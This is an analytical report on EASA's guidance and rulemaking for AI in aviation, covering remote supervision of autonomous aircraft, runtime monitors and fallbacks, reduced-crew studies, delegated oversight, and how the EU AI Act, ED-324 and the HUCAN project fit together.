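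The following figures are invented to illustrate how much the remote operator could contribute. The air taxi flies at 100 knots, about 51 metres per second, and must turn within 12 seconds to stay clear of the storm. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and open that aircraft's display, 10 seconds to understand the situation, and 5 seconds to choose and send a command. The command arrives after 20 seconds, when the aircraft is about 400 metres past the point where it had to turn.

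The result depends on what the designers have programmed the system to do when the 12 seconds run out. If the system waits for the supervisor, the aircraft flies into the storm. If it turns by itself, the aircraft may stay safe, but nobody has overseen the decision, and the operation was effectively at Level 3B for that turn. The designers could also let the system announce its choice and carry it out unless the supervisor objects, but a supervisor who is still working out where the other aircraft is has no good basis for objecting.

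An alert a minute ahead would give the supervisor comfortable time to deal with one aircraft. But earlier warnings are less certain, so more of them would be unnecessary. Alerts would also tend to arrive together, because one storm affects every aircraft near it. If five aircraft raised alerts at once and each took 20 seconds to handle, the fourth would get its answer after 80 seconds and the fifth after 100, both too late. A company that gives each supervisor a dozen aircraft is therefore assuming that no storm will affect more than three of them at once.

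Another remedy is to settle more before the flight. Yi proposes that regulators and operators define which decisions a system may automate, which need a person's confirmation, and which emergency decisions it may make alone for people to review later. The turn away from the storm would belong in the last group. The supervisor could make slower decisions, such as whether to launch when storms are forecast.

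In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". The role in this example is not realistic for a decision due in 12 seconds.

### Monitors, fallbacks and limits

When nobody can intervene in time, the protection has to be on the aircraft. EASA covers such protection under AI safety risk mitigation, the fourth of its building blocks, and has changed the block's purpose. In Issue 02, the block addresses the risk that remains when an applicant cannot fully meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives. It aims to make unintended or unexplainable outputs as unlikely as practicable, and to add a precaution until the industry has service experience. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the block in Proposed Issue 03 as managing the dangers of advanced automation with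 little or no direct human oversight.

The new purpose is hard to reconcile with Issue 02, where EASA says that safety risk mitigation is not meant to compensate for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis. That analysis includes the ethics-based assessment, whose first group of questions concerns human agency and oversight. Under Issue 02, an applicant could therefore add a monitor because nobody fully understands the model, but could hardly offer it as a replacement for missing oversight. EASA will need to clarify how much of this restriction still applies at Level 3.

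Most of the technical methods are familiar. A monitor checks the model's output against a physical limit, a second sensor or a simpler calculation, for example. If the air taxi's network reports a clear landing pad but a laser sensor measures a metre-high object in the middle of it, the monitor rejects the network's output. The monitor then stops the AI-based system from affecting the aircraft, which EASA calls passivation, and a conventional backup takes over.

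The backup is often the harder part to design, because an aircraft in flight can't just stop. The air taxi might fly at a fixed height to the nearest of several landing sites that the company surveyed in advance. This works only if enough charge remains to reach one. The monitor must therefore act early, and the route planner must keep at least one site within range throughout the flight, which can restrict where the aircraft may go.

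Limits on outputs don't require anyone to determine whether the model is wrong. Ordinary software could block any command to bank by more than 30 degrees, or to descend below 50 metres except over a surveyed site, and engineers can verify such rules by the usual methods. But the limits don't protect against a bad choice within them, such as choosing an approved site where people have gathered, and a strict limit could prevent a sharp turn needed in an emergency.

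In Issue 02, EASA suggests that the end user could switch off an AI-based function whose wrong outputs are distracting. A pilot who loses a runway outline this way can look out of the window. This measure doesn't work at Level 3B because no user is present, so the aircraft has to detect the problem and continue without the function. EASA also says that the safety assessment should cover the mitigation functions and may require them to be independent of the AI/ML constituent. It mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent as a more distant possibility, presumably much as authorities license pilots.

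### The study of reduced crews

Research on airliners with smaller crews provides the best evidence of what is lost when a person leaves the cockpit. Manufacturers had proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Single-pilot operations for entire flights might follow. EASA commissioned a study from a team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

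Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They identified several things the second pilot contributes that planned technology did not clearly replace.

The first is noticing that the other pilot is unwell. In a simulation published in 1971, a pilot's subtle incapacitation went undetected for 30 seconds to 4 minutes, and for 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues treat this as the standard for a machine to match. A co-pilot can see sweating, closing eyes or a change in skin colour, notice illogical inputs and ask questions. The team found no single instrument that measures every aspect of incapacitation. The medical journal article *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) similarly describes the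 sensors and algorithms needed as missing or not reliable enough.

Cabin crew could check on the pilot regularly, but with a check every 15 minutes, incapacitation would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency in the cabin made an error when choosing a diversion airport. The error was noticed only after the resting colleague returned and the two worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues expect that aircraft systems could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not all tasks and decisions.

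Resting pilots, like remote supervisors, know little about the situation when an alert arrives, but they may also have been asleep. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, recognise the danger and put on a mask. Crews also reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest period. A remote supervisor would be awake, but would have the same difficulty working out what was happening on a flight that another person or system had been managing.

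Pilots who stayed at the controls were not always alert either. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews still responded to an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as in normal operations, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

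EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, the report on the A350 experiments, describes the aim as finding potential problem areas, because there were too few participants to estimate how often hazards would occur. The team also could not judge how well some planned systems would work, because manufacturers did not share the details. The study therefore found that evidence for equal safety is missing, which is a weaker finding than eMCO being less safe. It used the current cockpit as its reference and did not test a Level 3 system.

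EASA accepted the conclusion and said it would focus on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It describes a future "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's performance and alertness. The technology's benefit would have to be demonstrated with both pilots present before EASA considered new ways of operating. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported the decision as a pause. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, saying that automation cannot compensate for the missing pilot without compromising safety.

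EASA's sequence would also suit delegated oversight, because shadow operations on ordinary flights would show what an oversight system misses while people are still there to catch it.

### Whether a machine can replace the overseer

The argument for delegated oversight is that protection matters more than who provides it. If a machine does everything useful that the absent person would have done, nothing of value is lost. That conclusion needs three premises:

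1. The oversight system detects the dangers that a person would detect, and in time to act.
2. It fails independently of the system it oversees.
3. Some person or organisation remains accountable for what happens.

The main objection to the first premise is that a system can detect only the dangers its designers thought of, or dangers similar to those in its training data. A person may sense that something is wrong without having a category for it. A defender of the premise can reply that people are poor at watching a system that almost never fails. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 works. That claim is too strong for aviation, where a second pilot caught the wrong diversion airport, but it is a fair reason not to compare a real machine with an ideal person.

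Both sides could be right about different dangers. Suppose the oversight system catches 99 per cent of the dangers its designers listed and 5 per cent of all others, while a person catches 90 per cent and 60 per cent. The system then catches more dangers overall only if unlisted ones make up less than about 14 per cent of the total. Nobody can know that share before the aircraft enters service. It is probably smaller for a cargo drone on a fixed route over the sea than for an air taxi in a city, so the first premise is more plausible for the drone.

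The second premise, independence, is easy to overestimate. If the air taxi's main system makes a dangerous error on one flight in 10,000, and the oversight system independently misses one error in 100, an error should get past both on only one flight in a million. But if a tenth of the main system's errors occur when a low sun blinds the cameras of both systems, errors would get past both about once in 92,000 flights, 11 times as often. Halving the number of other errors that the oversight system misses would lower this rate by only about 4 per cent.

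Engineers can reduce the overlap by using different sensors, different methods and separate development teams. Defenders can add that people are not fully independent either, since a remote supervisor may view the storm through the same camera that gave the aircraft misleading data. Both replies are reasonable, but reducing the overlap makes the first premise harder to meet. A simple monitor with a few fixed rules is relatively easy to keep independent, but it will miss much of what a person would see. A monitor that can recognise unusual situations will probably need a trained model, perhaps with similar data and similar blind spots. That model would need its own learning assurance, and EASA's initial limits on criticality could exclude it from the functions where oversight matters most.

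The third premise is easy to satisfy formally, because a law can always name someone. In the World Economic Forum article, Yi objects that a person can be formally responsible for a decision but unable to change it, because they lack the time, information or controls to do so. The supervisor with 12 seconds is in that position. At 3B, there is no end user to hold accountable.

Yi argues that accountability should follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives, through the manufacturer and the operator, to the regulator who approved the operation and any supervisor who was supposed to intervene. This is fairer than blaming the supervisor alone, but it also gives everyone somebody else to blame, and delegated oversight adds another party. After an accident, the maker of the main system could say that the oversight system should have caught the error,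 while the maker of the oversight system could say that the error should never have happened. Yi wants aircraft to record the information they received, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, which would at least give investigators a basis for dividing responsibility.

Accountability also serves a different purpose from oversight. It gives companies a reason to build safe aircraft and establishes whom injured passengers can sue, but an investigation six months later cannot redirect an air taxi that is flying toward a storm. Article 14 requires oversight during use, so a manufacturer could fully meet the third premise and still fail to comply.

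### Responses to the proposal

EASA does not appear to have published any responses to the consultation on Proposed Issue 03. On 5 December, its consultation page had the draft and the document for submitting comments. Ryan reported that the agenda for EASA's September conference included a panel on the benefits and risks of advanced automation.

Public opinion may also matter. money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reported in July that EASA was preparing a large public survey on how far people accept systems that make recommendations or even decisions, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. A Level 2 system gives its user that ability by definition. If most respondents insist on it, they will in effect be rejecting Level 3, including the remote form, where a person is still on call.

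## From guidance to binding rules

Neither Issue 02 nor the draft of Issue 03 is legally binding. According to a statement by EASA that the blog mefby quotes, the concept paper gives applicants objectives they can act on but is not yet final or fully detailed. A manufacturer that ignored LM-04, the objective on generalisation bounds, would not break the law. It would still need a certificate, and EASA could refuse one until the manufacturer had shown in some other way that the trained model was safe.

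### What each type of document can require

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | European Parliament and Council | Binding in every member state | Regulation 2018/1139 on civil aviation; the AI Act |
| Implementing or delegated regulation | European Commission | Binding, within the limits of the parent regulation | Regulation 748/2012 on initial airworthiness |
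| Certification specifications and other detailed specifications | EASA | Not law by themselves, but binding on an applicant once they form part of the requirements for a product | CS-25 for large aeroplanes |
| Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) | EASA | Voluntary: one accepted way to meet a requirement | Recognition of DO-178C for airborne software |
| Guidance material (GM) | EASA | None: it explains a requirement | Notes that accompany a specification |
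| Concept paper | EASA | None: it prepares for later rules | Issue 02 |

A single requirement for trained models could span most of these layers. A regulation might require a system to perform as intended in its approved conditions. A detailed specification could then require the developer to bound the model's error on new data. An AMC might name an industry standard for doing so, and GM might explain why a thousand frames from one landing do not count as a thousand independent samples. A developer could use its own method instead of the standard if it convinced the authority that the method worked, but it would still have to bound the error.

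EASA can issue specifications, AMC and GM by itself. For example, EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025), which concerns air traffic equipment rather than AI, proposes new AMC and GM for two regulations without changing the regulations themselves. Changing a regulation usually takes much longer. EASA has to send an opinion to the Commission, which drafts the legal text and needs the support of member states or, for delegated acts, no objection from Parliament or Council.

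### Applying the objectives to a single project

EASA can use its objectives before any of this is finished. When a company applies for a type certificate, it and EASA agree on a certification basis, which is the requirements the product must meet. If the published specifications do not cover a feature, or EASA and the company need to settle how to show compliance, EASA can open a certification review item (CRI). This document records the issue, EASA's position, the applicant's replies and the conclusion. The conclusion may be a special condition, which adds a requirement, or an agreed interpretation or means of compliance.

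Suppose a manufacturer wants to put the runway detector in an airliner as a Level 1A display at DAL C. The existing specifications require equipment to do its job and to fail rarely enough, but the usual software methods cannot show this for a neural network. EASA could open a CRI that lists the objectives from Issue 02 for that AI level and assurance level. Once EASA and the manufacturer agreed on the CRI, those objectives would in practice bind the manufacturer for that product. The 2022 special condition on machine learning in small aeroplanes used a similar approach, with the first concept paper as advisory material.

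A CRI suits the first few projects because EASA can adjust the evidence it asks for to a design nobody anticipated, but it is less suitable as a permanent arrangement. EASA consults publicly on special conditions but generally does not publish other CRIs. A competitor with a similar network may therefore have to negotiate from the beginning, and outsiders cannot check whether EASA treated the two companies alike. CRIs are also a tool for product certification, whereas an air traffic service provider that changes its own system usually has to satisfy its national authority, and authorities in different countries could ask for different evidence.

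### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, must meet these requirements directly, alongside the existing product rules. For products in Section B, which mostly covers transport, lawmakers chose to bring the requirements in through each sector's own rules.

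Aviation is in Section B. The amended Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products: the rule that classifies them as high-risk, a new article on testing, and the articles that amend other laws or close the Act. A company that certifies an AI component with EASA therefore does not need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

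The aviation entry in Section B mentions only uncrewed aircraft and their equipment, so a component of a crewed aircraft, such as an airliner, may not be high-risk through Annex I. This makes little practical difference, because the requirements do not apply directly in either case.

The exemption covers products, not companies. An airline that uses AI to select job applicants is using a high-risk system under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and must follow the Act itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *Aerospace Industry* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that rules on prohibited practices and staff knowledge of AI have applied to aerospace businesses since February 2025. Lawmakers have since softened the duty on staff knowledge, so companies must take measures to support that knowledge but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

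Article 108 connects the Act to aviation rules by amending Regulation 2018/1139. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, when the Commission adopts certain rules on AI systems that are safety components, the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, so a manufacturer cannot breach Article 108 itself, though it may later breach an aviation rule that the Commission wrote because of it.

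"Taken into account" is a fairly weak instruction compared with the one for machinery. In 2026, lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B and ordered the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules.

| | Aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do with the high-risk requirements | Take them into account | Ensure that its rules reflect the relevant ones |
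| Parts of the AI Act covered | Chapter III, Section 2 | The same section, plus articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports |
| Deadline | None | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The difference is easier to defend because aviation already has approved design organisations, mandatory incident reporting and continuing checks on aircraft in service. The lawmakers also state in the AI Act's recitals, which give the reasons for the law, that the Commission should take account of aviation's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities and approval procedures. But the Act sets no deadline for the aviation rules.

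### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provisions | Previous date | New date | Effect on aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Affects airlines and manufacturers only when they use such systems, for example in recruitment |
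| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Little: the main requirements do not apply directly to certified aviation products |
| Articles 102 to 110, including Article 108 | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | The Commission's duty began six days earlier |

A manufacturer therefore has not gained an extra year to certify a trained model. Article 108 refers to safety components and does not depend on when the high-risk classification takes effect, so the Commission must already consider the requirements when it adopts aviation rules.

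The Omnibus changed aviation law more through its smaller amendments. Article 108 originally required the Commission to take the AI Act into account in rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The lawmakers called the omission of other areas a matter for "technical correction" and extended the duty to seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, on aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. EASA's rulemaking plan already included aerodromes, but as a domain outside Article 108.

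The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. The slow version of the runway obstacle detector would qualify because its purpose is to prevent damage, even though its worst malfunction is minor. A tool that suggests a more economical cruising speed might have the same assurance level but fall outside the definition. Neither EASA's AI level nor its assurance level determines whether a system is a safety component, so an applicant may need a third classification to know which rules the AI Act has influenced.

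Finally, a new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in Section B products under real-world conditions. The state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it, and the developer must agree a testing plan with the authority. The tests must follow existing aviation rules, except where those rules would prevent the testing that the article is meant to allow. The article may add little for aircraft that already need permission for test flights. It could help more with ground systems, where a developer might want to run an air traffic controller's tool alongside normal traffic.

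### NPA 2025-07 as a legal text

EASA is writing the aviation rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, divides the work into four parts:

- A regulatory framework that responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.
- AMC and GM that apply to AI in any aviation domain.
- Changes to the rules of the domains in Article 108.
- Changes to the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes.

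NPA 2025-07 appears to provide the first half of this list. Its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications with associated AMC and GM. EASA can adopt all three without new legislation, but a manufacturer has to follow generic specifications only when a regulation or a certification basis requires it. The second proposal is meant to supply that requirement.

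According to Aerospace Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, which republishes EASA's notice, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI. It deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports EASA as saying that the proposal would help prepare for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". It therefore excludes Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which EASA added in Proposed Issue 03. Even if EASA adopted the proposal, the developer of a pilotless air taxi would still depend on the concept paper and project-specific agreements.

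The three subjects in EASA's notice correspond to much of Issue 02, but the notice does not name AI safety risk mitigation, the fourth building block. This is weak evidence that EASA has dropped the block, because it has only two objectives in Issue 02 and EASA could easily have merged them with the provisions on assurance. EASA seems to have kept the two gradings, the initial limit on criticality, and the ban on learning in service.

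EASA presents the proposal as its response to Chapter III, Section 2. The table below roughly maps that section to the objectives in Issue 02, on which EASA based the rulemaking.

| AI Act requirement | Closest part of Issue 02 |
|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Safety assessment; SA-03 on checking assumptions in service; SRM-01 on extra protection |
| Article 10, data | DM-01 to DM-08 on collecting, labelling and checking data |
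| Article 11, technical documentation | Plans, requirements and test records from the W-shaped process |
| Article 12, record-keeping | EXP-09 on recording data in operation |
| Article 13, transparency | EXP-10 to EXP-17 on explanations; user training |
| Article 14, human oversight | The AI level; most human factors objectives; ET-02 on over-reliance |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | LM-09 to LM-13 and IMP-08 to IMP-10; the information security objectives |

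The AI Act and EASA cover much the same subjects but scale their requirements differently. Under the AI Act, a system is either high-risk or not, and a developer of a high-risk system must address every article in the section. EASA instead requires less evidence when the possible harm is smaller. For the slow obstacle detector, Issue 02 lets the applicant decide whether to confirm that the data were complete (DM-08). A developer of a comparable safety component in a Section A product would have to show that the data were sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for their purpose.

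EASA can reasonably argue that "taken into account" leaves room for grading, and that aviation has long matched effort to severity. The AI Act also allows for a system's intended purpose, so it does not require identical evidence from everyone. But a critic could reply that a requirement has not been taken into account for an applicant who may skip it. EASA could answer this by setting a reduced minimum at DAL D, such as a short justification of the data's coverage, instead of leaving the objective out.

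### The consultation and the second proposal

AIN reported a three-month consultation when EASA published the proposal in November 2025, but Ryan writes that comments closed in March 2026, so EASA seems to have allowed extra time. In September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. EASA usually publishes comments together with its answers, and neither appears to be public yet. It is therefore unknown what manufacturers, air traffic bodies or national authorities asked EASA to change, or whether EASA agreed.

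The European Cockpit Association has taken the clearest public position, which is that humans should keep sole decision-making authority. If EASA accepted this in full, it would have to remove Level 2B from the proposal and probably restrict 2A. EASA could make a smaller concession by keeping both levels but setting a minimum time in which the pilot must be able to intervene. This would address part of the pilots' concern and add a limit that Issue 02 lacks.

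Halldale's article on the proposal includes an industry comment on how training companies could use machine learning to adapt lessons to each student, drawing on the large amount of data from training sessions. The ban on safety-related systems that keep learning in service would still allow this with a frozen model, which can choose different exercises for different students because its inputs change while its weights stay the same. The ban would affect only a product that updated its weights after each session, and its developer could instead collect the new data and release a tested update. EASA could avoid needless objections by explaining this distinction in the GM.

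EASA originally planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. It had not done so by September, and there is no sign that it has since. The task is large because EASA intends to amend 14 numbered regulations and three other sets of rules, which are listed in the terms of reference. These rules cover design, maintenance, flight operations, drones, air taxis, pilots, controllers, air traffic equipment, aerodromes, ground handling and information security.

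The runway detector shows why one general text is not enough. The manufacturer needs design rules that specify the evidence required for the network. The airline needs operating rules that specify when crews may use the display and what to do if it fails. The training organisation needs rules on teaching pilots the detector's limits, and the maintenance organisation needs to know whether a scratched camera lens takes the system outside its operational design domain (ODD). If EASA changed only the design rules, pilots could be given a well-tested detector without being taught when to ignore it.

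The second proposal will also take longer to have legal effect, because changes to regulations have to go through the Commission. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules the rulemaking, the work on the Issue 03 guidance and a separate project on AI tools in the same phase, from 2024 to 2027. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the final concept paper under the current roadmap, so any later extension of the objectives should come through rulemaking or a new roadmap.

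### The industry standard ED-324

Developers will need detailed methods as well as rules, and EASA is relying on ED-324 (designated ARP6983 in the US) for many of them. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE started work on it in 2019 and described the draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. The draft covers air traffic systems and aircraft, with or without a crew aboard, but is narrower than Issue 02 in most other respects.

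| | Issue 02 | ED-324, draft of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning techniques | Supervised and unsupervised | Supervised only |
| Learning in service | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Highest level for aircraft | DAL C | DAL C |
| Highest level for air traffic systems | SWAL 3 or AL 4 | SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| What determines the amount of evidence | AI level and assurance level | Effect on safety |
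| Human factors and information security | Included | Outside the scope |

The limits in the Issue 02 column are those for supervised learning. For air traffic systems, the draft ED-324 goes one assurance level higher than EASA's initial limits, so a developer could follow it completely for an item at SWAL 2 that EASA would still exclude. The committee's choice is consistent with EASA's own table of objectives, which lists DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 as equivalent. EASA would have to change its limit or explain the exception before adopting the standard for air traffic systems.

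The committee does not list the AI level among the factors that determine what evidence is needed. Under the draft, the slow obstacle alert and the slow automatic brake would need similar learning evidence, because both are DAL D. This fits Issue 02 reasonably well, because the AI level there mainly affects the human factors work, which the committee left out.

The draft uses the term "machine learning constituent", much like EASA's "AI/ML constituent", for the point where developers move from ordinary system development to the new process. The constituent can contain several hardware and software items or form part of a single one. Developers still assess the system's hazards as usual, and they cannot use the standard if the result is above its limits. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A correct model can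 still make errors at a permitted rate, because the committee defines safety by performance thresholds and acceptable error.

EASA could make ED-324 a means of compliance by naming it in an AMC, as it does with DO-178C. Developers could then follow the standard instead of defending each method from first principles, though they could still propose a better method. But the standard could cover only part of EASA's scheme. AI assurance accounts for just under half of the objectives listed in Issue 02's table, and ED-324 will not cover all of those because some concern unsupervised learning.

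Companion technical reports will cover some of the remaining topics. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists assessments of human factors and information security concerns with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on reinforcement learning, worked examples and supporting information should follow by 30 June 2027. The assessments may not give developers an accepted method for resolving the concerns they identify.

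The standard itself is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE announced its own review that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee planned another SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA cannot safely recognise the standard while its text may still change. Even if the committee meets the December date, the worked examples will come six months later, and until then the first users will have little help interpreting the standard.

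### The HUCAN project

The European research project HUCAN had a wider aim than EASA's rulemaking. It set out to design a single certification approach for advanced automation in air traffic management, with or without AI. To prepare for this, *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) surveyed existing approaches, comparing the AI Act and EASA's guidance with American work, international standards and methods from road transport. The survey covers checks on a system's input data, on the model itself and on its results. Later stages of the project were to combine the useful parts into a new approach and test whether people could use it.

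A single approach could treat the pilot's role the same way in conventional and machine-learned autoland systems, as the FAA also prefers. Contissa and colleagues stress that advanced automation and AI are distinct and that either can exist without the other, so regulators could require learning assurance only for the system with a trained model. The drawback is that conventional systems that have worked safely for decades would face new human factors requirements.

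The project also had to connect EASA's levels with SESAR's automation scale:

| EASA level | SESAR level | The person's role, according to HUCAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0, low automation | Makes and carries out all decisions |
| 1B | 1, decision support | Decides with the help of feasible options |
| 2A | 2, resolution support | Evaluates and refines the system's solutions |
| 2B | 3, conditional automation | Assigns tasks to the system or keeps them |
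| 3A | 4, confined automation | Supervises on request or outside the system's normal domain |
| 3B | 5, full automation | None |

The SESAR and EASA level numbers correspond, but their definitions do not always match. Suppose a tool proposes a new heading for an aircraft, and the controller adjusts it and gives the instruction by radio. HUCAN's description would place this at SESAR level 2 and therefore at EASA's 2A. Under EASA's definitions, the tool would be at 1B, because it gives advice and the controller carries it out. A developer who relied on the conversion could prepare human factors evidence that EASA does not require for that tool.

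The same conversion could also obscure who can act without approval. SESAR's scale assumes that perception and analysis are fully automated at every level, so it separates systems mainly by how much they automate decisions and execution. A developer who moves from a research project to an EASA application should therefore classify the system again from its tasks rather than convert its SESAR level.
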